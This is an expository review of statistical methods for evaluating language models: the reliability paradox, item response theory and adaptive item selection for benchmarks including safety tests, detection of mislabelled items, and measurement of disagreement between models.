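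In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) argues that there is no real paradox. The strength of evidence for an average effect depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio, and one can't be inferred from the other. If the standard deviations in the invented example were swapped, to 15 milliseconds for the true slowdowns and 10 for the error, the sum of the variances would still be 325 and t would still be 19.6, but reliability would rise from 0.31 to 0.69.

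Krajcsi points out that nobody has checked a representative set of tasks, so it is unclear whether stable effects usually come with poor reliability in practice. The studies reporting low reliability, including Hedge and colleagues', mostly chose tasks scored by subtraction, which itself tends to lower reliability. The evidence therefore supports checking a task's reliability before using it to rank people, but it is too selective to show that stable effects generally separate people badly.

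Researchers can also redesign the tasks. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) tried to make distractions harder to ignore. Their flanker task used large arrows set close together, and the row shifted position at random so that people could not fix their eyes on the target in advance. They also combined two other tasks into one, so that a word's meaning and its position on the screen could both conflict with the right answer. In some versions, a third of the trials required a second response to the distracting information, which stopped people from blurring their vision to avoid reading it.

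The new flanker task needed 72 trials to reach what Kucina and colleagues call good reliability, while Hedge and colleagues' version needed 614. The improvement came mainly from larger average effects and larger differences between people, so the two can increase together. Presenting the tasks as a video game was unnecessary.

Kucina and colleagues label good reliability as 0.9, but they describe it as a true spread between people about twice the standard error of a person's score. As a share of variance, that is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between old and new tasks, because both had to meet the same standard. However, participants for the new tasks came from an online work platform, while those for the old tasks were students, and a more varied group would raise reliability by itself. The estimates also describe consistency within a testing session,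 and rankings made several weeks apart would probably agree less.

A different reply accepts the problem and extends it. Hedge and colleagues had noted that unreliable tasks can still reveal differences between groups if those differences are large enough, and some later researchers concluded that reliability hardly matters for comparing groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, reject that conclusion. They argue that it confuses a difference between two conditions that the same people experience with a difference between two sets of people. For groups that researchers can identify without error,

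observed group difference = true group difference × √reliability

where both differences are in standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.4, a true difference of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.5. By the formula they use for sample size, an 80% chance of detecting it then takes about 123 people in total instead of 49.

Krajcsi appears to contradict this by stating that reliability alone has no effect on comparisons of averages, but the two sides hold different things constant. Karvelis and Diaconescu hold the gap between groups constant relative to the true spread between people, so the gap in milliseconds widens as people vary more. Krajcsi holds the gap in milliseconds constant, so more variation between people only makes the gap harder to detect. Both accounts imply that measurement error makes group differences harder to detect. The same should apply to groups of models, such as open-weight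 and proprietary ones.

### Language models as experimental subjects

Evidence on whether the paradox extends to language models is still indirect. The most relevant evidence comes from CogBattery, Hou and colleagues' study of 54 models. In one task, the model judges whether a string of letters follows a grammar, then bets one or two sweets on its answer. The researchers wanted to compare accuracy on high and low bets to see whether a model bets more when it is more likely to be right.

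They could make this comparison for only 17 models, because 29 of the others always bet low and the remaining eight always bet high. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, judged 86.7% of the strings correctly and never bet high.

As in the paradox, a task designed for people failed to separate individuals, but the mechanism is different. The students in Hedge and colleagues' studies all had scores, which were too similar to rank. Here most models had no score, and recording them as having a difference of zero would be a mistake. A rerun with the bets labelled A and B suggested that most constant betting came from a preference for one label.

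Hou and colleagues then examined whether models that do well on one task also do well on others, which required one score per model on each task. They used measures of performance, such as accuracy, instead of differences between conditions. They said the differences ran in mixed directions, were undefined for some models and often had low reliability. They cite Hedge and colleagues for the low reliability, but that evidence comes from people. The choice was cautious, but it does not show that differences between conditions rank models badly.

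The performance scores had reliabilities between 0.869 and 0.999 on every task except betting, where reliability was 0.515. Two working-memory tasks correlated at only 0.076 across models, compared with 0.317 across people. Measurement error cannot explain the weak correlation across models, because both tasks had reliabilities of at least 0.972 for them.

Differences in performance between conditions may distinguish individual models better than individual students. In the Stroop task, the model has to name a colour and ignore a word that may name a different one. A conflicting word raised the models' error rate by 37 percentage points on average, but by only about 9 points in the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more. For people, the increase was 5 points. Models therefore seem to differ widely in how much the conflicting word affects their accuracy. This is an inference from group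 averages, and a proper test would check whether the same models show the largest increases in errors on a new set of trials.

If the inference is right, the reliabilities were probably high because the models varied so much. They ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and the main dimension underlying their scores correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of size. Reliabilities may therefore be lower for a few models of similar ability, which are what a buyer usually has to choose between.

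Retesting also works differently for a model. Hou and colleagues took one response per step at a temperature of zero. When they reran 51 of the models to collect probabilities, more than 95% of the responses matched the originals. A second session with the same items would therefore make almost any difference score look reliable, because the models would repeat even their accidental errors. To learn whether the ranking holds for the task in general, researchers would have to use new items.

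### Capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks have largely been selected in the opposite way. Researchers tend to adopt a benchmark when models' scores on it are spread out, and lose interest when most scores approach the maximum. If so, the paradox should mainly affect experiments that claim an effect for language models in general, and affect leaderboards much less. This is an inference from how people choose benchmarks, and it may not hold for a particular benchmark.

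A formula from Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, makes it possible to check. They tested more than 250 people on 14 tasks to study how reliability grows with the number of trials. For items marked right or wrong, they derived

reliability = items/(items + C)

C = mean × (1 − mean)/variance − 1

where the mean and variance are those of people's true accuracies. A small C means that a short test is enough. The formula assumes that each person has a stable level of ability and does not learn or tire during the test.

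Applying it to models is an extrapolation, but an example with invented numbers shows how the spread of accuracy affects the number of items needed. Suppose a varied group of models has a mean accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. C is then about 9.7, and 87 items give a reliability of 0.9. For a group of close competitors with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points, C is 599, and the same reliability requires about 5,400 items.

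These item counts are somewhat too high for a leaderboard, because the formula counts differences in item difficulty as error, and a ranking on shared items can leave those differences out. Treating observed accuracies as true ones makes the counts too low, because chance spreads the observed accuracies further apart. Kadlec and colleagues provide a correction for this.

The paradox is most likely to recur when researchers subtract one benchmark score from another, for example to measure how much a model gains from extra reasoning time or loses when a problem contains irrelevant information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 models attempt a set of mathematics problems with and without a distracting sentence. Their true accuracies without the sentence have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 2 points. The ordinary scores then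 have a reliability of 100/104, or 0.96.

Suppose also that the sentence lowers accuracy by 6 points on average, and that the true loss has a standard deviation of 1 point across models. The error variance of the loss is 2² + 2², or 8, so the measured losses have a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The average loss has a t value of 12.6, so the sentence almost certainly lowers these models' accuracy in general. But a ranking of the models by how well they resist distraction has a reliability of 1/9, or 0.11, even though both sets of scores are highly reliable.

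Raising that reliability to 0.8 through length alone would take 32 times as many problems. Kucina and colleagues' results suggest first trying sentences that distract the models more, since these might increase the differences between models as well as the average loss.

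## The view that test items should be chosen for how well they separate models

Lengthening a test makes its ranking more reliable only if the new items separate the models. An item that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking. On this view, a designer should measure how well each item separates models and then build the test from the items that separate them best. The usual tool for measuring this is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.

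### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory describes a language model by its ability, a number that researchers infer from its passes and failures. Each item has a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. In the two-parameter version, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*,

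chance of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Plotted against ability, this gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at b.

Researchers fit the curves to a response matrix by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded results most probable. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers commonly set the mean of the models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so that an ability of 0 is the average for the models in the fit.

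Fisher information measures how much an item helps to locate a model's ability. In the two-parameter version,

information = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of passing. Take a model of ability 0 and an item with a discrimination of 2. If the item's difficulty is 0, P is 0.5 and the information is 4 × 0.25, or 1.0. If the difficulty is 3, P is about 0.0025 and the information is about 0.01. The evaluator could have predicted that failure, so watching it happen adds almost nothing.

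Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). Twenty-five items of difficulty 0 would give a standard error of 0.2, while twenty-five of difficulty 3 would give 2.0, twice the standard deviation of ability among all the models in the fit.

The same contrast appears when two models take one item. Suppose their abilities are 0 and 0.5. On an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.25, they would pass 38% and 62% of the time. If the difficulty were 3, they would pass 0.2% and 0.7% of the time, and an evaluator would need far more attempts to tell them apart.

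High discrimination also has a drawback, because a highly discriminating item is informative only over a narrow range of ability. For a model of ability 0, an item with a discrimination of 0.5 gives a sixteenth as much information as one with a discrimination of 2 if both have a difficulty of 0, but nearly four times as much if both have a difficulty of 3. Highly discriminating items are therefore best when the designer already knows roughly how able the models are.

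### Items that everyone passes or fails

Items that every model solves, or that none solves, cannot help to rank those models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five older benchmarks. Of these problems, 17.3% were solved by every model and 9.8% by none, so more than a quarter had no effect on the order of the models. Hakim counts 55.9% of the problems as discriminating, which leaves about 17% in neither group.

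These shares are for all 31 models. Any smaller group of them would agree on at least as many problems, and probably more if its members were close in ability. A buyer choosing between a few similar models could easily find that most problems in an old benchmark don't help tell them apart.

An entire benchmark can also become saturated, which means that the strongest models score too close together for it to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures how closely the top models' scores bunch together on 60 text benchmarks, and finds more bunching on older benchmarks and less on those with many items. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as surpassed once any family of models reaches 80%, which has happened to nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks in its sample. But a test can still be useful at that score, because items that a model has an 80% chance of passing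 give 64% of the information they would give at 50%.

Items that every model passes can also be useful for tracking changes in a single model. If a model starts to fail one after an update, the evaluator has good evidence of a change. A designer who deletes these items to rank models more efficiently may make the test worse at detecting regressions.

### Choosing each item from the previous answers

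No fixed set of items suits both weak and strong models. Some human exams use computerised adaptive testing, which chooses items for each test taker based on their earlier answers. Hofmann and colleagues built a version called Fluid Benchmarking for language models.

They first fitted the two-parameter curves to the results of 102 models, separately for each of six benchmarks. To test a new model, they hold the difficulties and discriminations fixed and start from a provisional estimate of its ability. They give the model the item with the most Fisher information at that estimate, grade the answer, revise the estimate, and repeat with the remaining items. The test ends after a set number of items.

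In an example with invented numbers, the evaluator starts by assuming that the model's ability comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model passes an item of discrimination 2 and difficulty 0, and the ability estimate rises to 0.52. It then fails an item of difficulty 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.16. The standard error has dropped from 1 to about 0.6 after only two answers, because both items were close to the model's level.

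Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints from the training of six models. To measure validity, they used one benchmark to predict each checkpoint's rank on another that measures the same ability. To measure stability, they added up all the changes in score between successive checkpoints and divided by the overall change during training. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
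|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, choosing items adaptively hardly improves the prediction of ranks, but it halves the fluctuation. Estimating ability from random items does not reduce the fluctuation at that length. On longer tests, therefore, the gain in validity comes mostly from the scoring, and the gain in stability comes mostly from the choice of items.

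The method also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, OLMo2-7B's percentage-correct score levelled off in the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept rising. The model was still improving on the harder items, but the easy items almost hid this in the average.

An evaluator can stop an adaptive test when the ability estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping once the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. On HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through. But both neighbours' estimates contain error, so a gap of that size would be only about 0.7 times the standard error of the difference between them. Separating them would take a stricter rule and many more items.

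Checkpoints are also easy to separate because they range from models that barely beat guessing to fully trained ones, whereas a buyer compares finished products. And an adaptive test may give two models different items, which prevents an evaluator from subtracting their results item by item, the easiest way to make a comparison more precise. For two models of similar ability, it may be better to choose informative items once and give both models the same set.

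### Choosing items on which a panel disagrees

In *DISCO*, Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) choose such a fixed set without estimating ability or difficulty. They run a panel of existing models on the whole benchmark and record the probability each model gives to each answer option. They then score every item by how much these probabilities differ between models and keep the highest-scoring items, usually 100.

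Their justification is a proposition about a randomly chosen member of the panel. The information that its answer to one item gives about its overall score is

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the answer is when nobody knows which model gave it, and the second is how uncertain it is, on average, when the model is known. The difference, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is what the answer reveals about which model gave it.

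Suppose four models answer items with two options, A and B. On one item, two models give A a probability of 100% and the other two give B a probability of 100%. The entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit and the average entropy of their individual predictions is 0, so the answer gives 1 bit of information. On another item, all four models give each option a probability of 50%. Both entropies are 1 bit, so the answer gives no information. The method therefore favours items on which models confidently give different answers over items on which they are all uncertain.

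Rubinstein and colleagues also use a simpler measure, which adds up the highest probability that any model gave to each option. Apart from a constant factor, the first item scores 2 and the second scores 1.

The proposition assumes that no two models have the same overall score, so identifying a model is equivalent to knowing its score. This excludes models with equal averages but different profiles, which are the hardest case for anyone looking for differences. The proposition also treats items one at a time, so a hundred items that all split the panel in the same way could each rank highly while adding little to one another.

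After choosing the items, Rubinstein and colleagues trained a predictor on the panel to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from its full set of answer probabilities on the 100 items. They tested it on MMLU with models newer than those in the panel.

| Items | Prediction from | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | percentage correct | 3.45 points | 0.916 |
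| 100 random | answer probabilities | 1.81 points | 0.933 |
| 100 with most disagreement | answer probabilities | 1.07 points | 0.987 |

The reduction in error comes mostly from the richer predictor, and the improvement in ranking comes mostly from choosing items by disagreement. The results are impressive for a test less than 1% as long as the original, but the models ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, which makes a high rank correlation easier to achieve. The average error is about a point, so the predictions cannot reliably order two models whose true accuracies differ by less than that.

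DISCO also reproduces any fault in the average it predicts. Two models that choose different wrong answers on an item behave differently, but the final output for each is still one predicted accuracy. The answer probabilities would be more useful for comparing profiles if the evaluator kept them, but they are available only for questions with fixed options, and many commercial models do not expose them. DISCO is also limited to items already in a benchmark, unlike methods that synthesise inputs to separate two given models.

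### Shorter safety tests

Selecting items is harder for safety benchmarks because many models behave safely on nearly every item. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking and several fixed selections to six safety benchmarks. They adapted DISCO to pass/fail results because they had no answer probabilities for closed models.

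For each benchmark, they repeatedly held out ten models, fitted the item parameters to the others, and compared the held-out models' ranking on a subset with their ranking on the full test. The table gives the rank correlations at the number of items where Fluid Benchmarking first reached 0.90, or where the search ended.

| Benchmark | Full length | Subset | Fluid | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
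| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Careful selection clearly helped on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTest. Its advantage on AIR-Bench nearly disappeared by about 50 items, because the benchmark has few highly discriminating items and a random sample of that size already ranks the models well. On HarmBench, random selection was just as good from the start.

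SafetyBench is the most instructive failure. With 19 items, selection by item response theory gave a correlation of about 0.71, against 0.46 for random choice. But random choice passed 0.90 at about 556 items, while Fluid Benchmarking had not reached it at 3,000. One likely cause is that only 29 models had taken the test. With ten held out, Spagliardi and colleagues had 19 results from which to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. Another selection rule, which took items evenly from four bands of difficulty, reached 0.91, compared with 0.82 for Fluid Benchmarking. Choosing items purely for information may have produced a narrower test than the original.

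Spagliardi and colleagues expected selection to help most where discrimination varied widely between items, but the amount of variation was a poor predictor of how much selection helped. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafetyTest, where selection helped a great deal, and varied widely on SafetyBench.

They also argue that ability estimates can separate models at the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, but their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. However, a wide range of estimates doesn't mean that each estimate is precise. On 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 unsafe responses and one, which an ordinary average with error bars would already distinguish. The difference between one unsafe response and two could easily be luck, even if the two models' ability estimates are far apart.

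### A score for the whole benchmark

A designer may want to compare entire benchmarks before examining their items. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, define a discriminability score for this purpose:

discriminability = (standard deviation of model scores/mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

The paper rates a score above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as poor. In a test of 11 models, the competition problems of AIME 2024 scored 0.74 and MATH-500 scored 0.16.

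Dividing by the mean makes the score depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose that models average 80% on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that every pair is more than 2 points apart. The discriminability score is 10/80, or 0.125. If the evaluator reports error rates instead, the mean becomes 20% and the score becomes 0.5. The score has gone from poor to good, even though the test separates the models as well as before. Hard benchmarks such as AIME therefore have an advantage unrelated to how well they separate models.

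The formula also ignores the number of items. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the formula counts any two models that don't tie as different. But the score of a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard error of about 9 points. Heineman and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio at least includes a measure of noise.

When Qian and colleagues kept only the 35% of items that contributed most to discriminability, rankings from repeated samples of those items had an average rank correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for both the full benchmarks and a random selection of items. Choosing items by discriminability alone widened the gaps between models but made their order less reliable.

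### Dependence on the models used for fitting

Every method of selecting items relies on earlier results from other models. The choice of those models affects the estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination, because the two-parameter curves are only approximate. If the curves were exactly right, an item's difficulty and discrimination would be the same whichever models an evaluator used to estimate them, apart from the choice of scale.

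*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of MMLU's 14,042 questions separately from two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. Both groups came from the same leaderboard, whose 1,000 entries reduce to 50 combinations of model family and size. The high correlation means the estimates are precise for that population, but not that they would hold for models with a new architecture or training method.

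Evaluators often have far fewer models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that questioning the same model again may reduce noise but does not add an independent respondent. DISCO's rank correlation on MMLU rose from 0.65 with three source models to 0.84 with 30 and 0.97 with 100.

Estimation can fail even with a large pool of models. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) had results from 2,211 models, but a standard package for item response theory failed to produce estimates on four of six benchmarks. They attribute such failures to awkward data, such as items on which nearly all models give the same result. Their own algorithm converged, so better software can solve this computational problem.

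New models that are stronger than the whole pool cause a more basic problem. Hofmann and colleagues note that all items that no earlier model solved receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model will quickly reach those items and then have no basis for choosing among them. They recommend refitting the curves regularly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes adding new items when a model falls outside the range of the existing ones. Both remedies require continuing work, so selecting items this way makes most sense for a benchmark that will be used to test many models.

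### Different profiles on a single scale

A single ability scale also limits which differences a test can represent. Since every item's discrimination is positive, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of passing every item. If two models' order reverses between subjects, as when OpenBuddy leads on adjectives and Smaug leads on logical deduction, the reversal is counted as error.

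Choosing items by discrimination can remove evidence of some differences between models. A test might have 90 mathematics items and ten on the order of adjectives. The estimated ability will mostly reflect mathematics, and if skill with adjectives is unrelated to it, those ten items will have low discrimination. An adaptive test will rarely include them, because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. The shorter test would rank the models more consistently on mathematics but lose the only items that could show a difference in grammar.

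The same concern applies to safety. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. In WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, they count a wrong answer as safe, so a model could score well through ignorance rather than by refusing.

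Researchers can fit several abilities per model, but this takes more data. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports severe misfit in an earlier method that estimated up to 15 traits from 395 models. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one ability per benchmark than with several per benchmark or a single ability for all six benchmarks, which cover different subjects.

Another solution is to keep the single scale and study departures from it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fixed the item parameters, re-estimated each model's ability on each part of the data, and subtracted the model's own average. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, did better than their own average on preference tests and worse on factual questions. The typical departure was modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability.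 Item response theory can therefore help describe profiles, as long as the designer hasn't already discarded the items that depart from the scale.

### Low discrimination and faulty labels

An item may also have low discrimination because its answer key is wrong. If strong models answer correctly but are marked wrong, passing the item no longer indicates higher ability. Dropping such items improves the ranking. Hofmann and colleagues found that a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. But dropping an item instead of correcting its key loses a question that might separate models well.

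Land and Bikel look for such items directly, using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They add two parameters to each curve:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. They fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If an item is merely hard, d = 1 fits better because stronger models match the key more often. If the key is wrong, d = 0 usually fits better because stronger models match it less often.

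Of the 200 items that this comparison marked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, compared with 72.5% of the 200 items with the lowest discrimination in a two-parameter fit. GPT-5.4 judged which items were mislabelled by combining the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could count as an error in the answer key. The advantage over low discrimination is still large enough to suggest that a designer should check suspicious items before deleting them.

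Stronger models can also do worse on an item whose answer key is correct, because of how the evaluator presents the item. On 115 of Hakim's 1,485 problems, the small models had higher average accuracy than the large ones. When Hakim gave these problems to seven models with an instruction to answer briefly, the small models' lead fell from 44.2 to 14.8 percentage points, and the large models moved ahead on the school mathematics problems in this set. Item discrimination therefore depends on the prompt as well as the question, and an evaluator who changes the elicitation protocol may have to estimate it again.

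Even mislabelled test items can reveal differences between models. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with the faulty answer key 78% of the time on items that Land and Bikel's method marked as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests. The results don't show which explanation is correct, but a designer who had kept only correctly labelled, highly discriminating items would have missed the anomaly.

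## The view that tests should seek out inputs on which models disagree

Some researchers search for new inputs on which models give different answers and compare the models on those, whereas DISCO selects items from an existing benchmark. In their view, most ordinary questions waste an evaluator's effort because the models handle them in the same way.

### Disagreement at equal accuracy

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) counted how often pairs of models chose different answers on MMLU-Pro. Models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. For models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

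Yang and Wang then tested whether the choice of model could change a study's result. In a published trial of a literacy programme, trained people had scored children's essays, and the programme had an effect size of 0.44. When eight models scored the same essays, the analysis showed a benefit with every model's scores, but the effect size ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. A second study had used human coders to show that Russian state television links officials to good economic news more than to bad. When the eight models did the coding, two produced the opposite result.

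Close agreement with the human scores did not guarantee a similar estimate. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but gave a fairly small effect. Gemma's scores had a correlation of only 0.65 but gave the estimate closest to the original.

A simulation of a drug trial shows how this can happen. The true effect was 1.0, and the labels came from three artificial annotators.

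| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed cases among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed cases among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The last two annotators are almost equally accurate, but they bias the estimate in opposite directions because their errors fall on different patients. This is a good reason to care about which items a model gets wrong. The two reanalyses are weaker evidence about models with equal averages, because the eight models differed in size and in how well they matched the human coders.

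### How much disagreement to expect

If two models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the first is right and the second wrong on 16% of items (0.8 × 0.2), and the reverse happens on another 16%. They therefore differ in correctness on 32% of items by chance alone. Yang and Wang counted all items on which the models' answers differed, including those both models got wrong. The table gives both rates for independent models, assuming ten answer options and wrong answers chosen at random.

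| Accuracy of both models | Differ in correctness | Give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 80% |
| 60% | 48% | 62% |
| 70% | 42% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 36% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Expected disagreement falls steeply as accuracy rises. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that two independent observers with 95% accuracy would agree 90.5% of the time. A raw disagreement rate therefore mostly reflects the models' accuracy. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would give different answers to half the questions, which is more than any pair of Yang and Wang's stronger models did. Yang and Wang's disagreement rates are high in absolute terms, but they suggest that the models make more similar mistakes than independent models would.

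Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for accuracy:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. An error consistency of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and 1 means their errors always fall on the same items. Wang's measurements imply that two models with 80% accuracy typically differ in correctness on about 16% of items. Their observed agreement is 0.84 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

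Other evidence shows that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, while random choice would give 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The models still missed different items, though. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the items, while at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4%.

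The independence baseline cannot show that two models differ. If one model passed every item with a probability of 80%, two runs of that model would also differ in correctness on 32% of the items. An evaluator also needs to measure how often two runs of the same model disagree. Wang's results on MATH500 suggest that this second baseline can be high. If the model-by-item interaction makes up less than a fifth of the variance between two models of similar accuracy, rerunning one model would produce at least four fifths as many disagreements as comparing the two.

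Yang and Wang did not include a rerun. They argue that fixed prompts and deterministic decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable token, rule out random noise, but in practice these settings don't fully remove it. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each and saw accuracy vary by up to 15% between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such variation to the type and number of processors and to how many requests they handle at once. Small rounding differences can change the output when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied.

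*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this kind of noise. A fixed version of a model judged pairs of answers ten times at a temperature of zero, and two runs gave different verdicts on about 5% of the pairs. That much noise could not explain disagreement on 16% of questions, let alone 38%, although the tasks differ and the rate on MMLU-Pro could be higher or lower. The differing verdicts were concentrated in about an eighth of the pairs, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A search for disagreements is especially likely to pick such inputs.

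Probabilities help to identify disagreements between models that are nearly identical. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, they choose different answers despite being almost the same. Goel and colleagues developed a measure that uses the probabilities and also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It does not replace a rerun, because its observed agreement is the chance that two randomly drawn answers, one from each model, match, and this is only one half for two identical models that give each of two options 50%.

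In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answers every question five times. This gives 25 pairings between two models' answers and ten pairings among each model's own answers, which could supply both baselines. The attempts should be independent, however. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions became correlated when every question in a run used the same random seed or worked examples.

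### Images designed to divide two networks

The idea of constructing inputs on which models disagree comes partly from vision research. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) wanted to know which neural networks recognise images in the most human-like way. Networks that classify ordinary images almost perfectly must mostly agree on them, so those images reveal little about how the networks differ.

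Their method begins with two networks, A and B, and two categories, such as the digits 7 and 3. The aim is an image that A classifies as a 7 and B as a 3. They score each candidate image by

controversiality = the smallest of: A's probability for 7, 1 − A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, 1 − B's probability for 7

Because the score is the smallest of the four values, it is high only when both networks are confident. For example, if A gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.05, while B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.1, the four values are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. If B gave 3 a probability of only 0.05, the score would fall to 0.05, however confident A was.

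The search starts from random noise. A program calculates which small pixel changes would raise the score most, makes them, and repeats until the score stops rising. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. They did this for every ordered pair of digits, so each network in a pair was pushed towards each digit equally often.

The researchers do not need to know the correct answer during the search, because if two networks disagree, at least one must be wrong. People then decide which network is right. Thirty participants viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present.

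Most of the nine networks were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels. Images designed to make two of these networks disagree often looked like meaningless noise to people, so both networks' labels were wrong. The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative network, which had also learned what images of each digit look like. None of the networks predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

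*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to separate networks that other tests had left nearly tied. The six networks shared one architecture but had learned different tasks, such as identifying faces or classifying objects. Participants arranged pairs of computer-generated faces by how different they looked, and the researchers checked how well each network predicted the arrangement. There were three sets of faces, each seen by a different group of 30 people.

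| Set of faces | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | No network significantly better than all the others |
| Evenly spaced from identical to very different | No network significantly better than all the others |
| Designed to divide the networks | One network significantly better than the other five |

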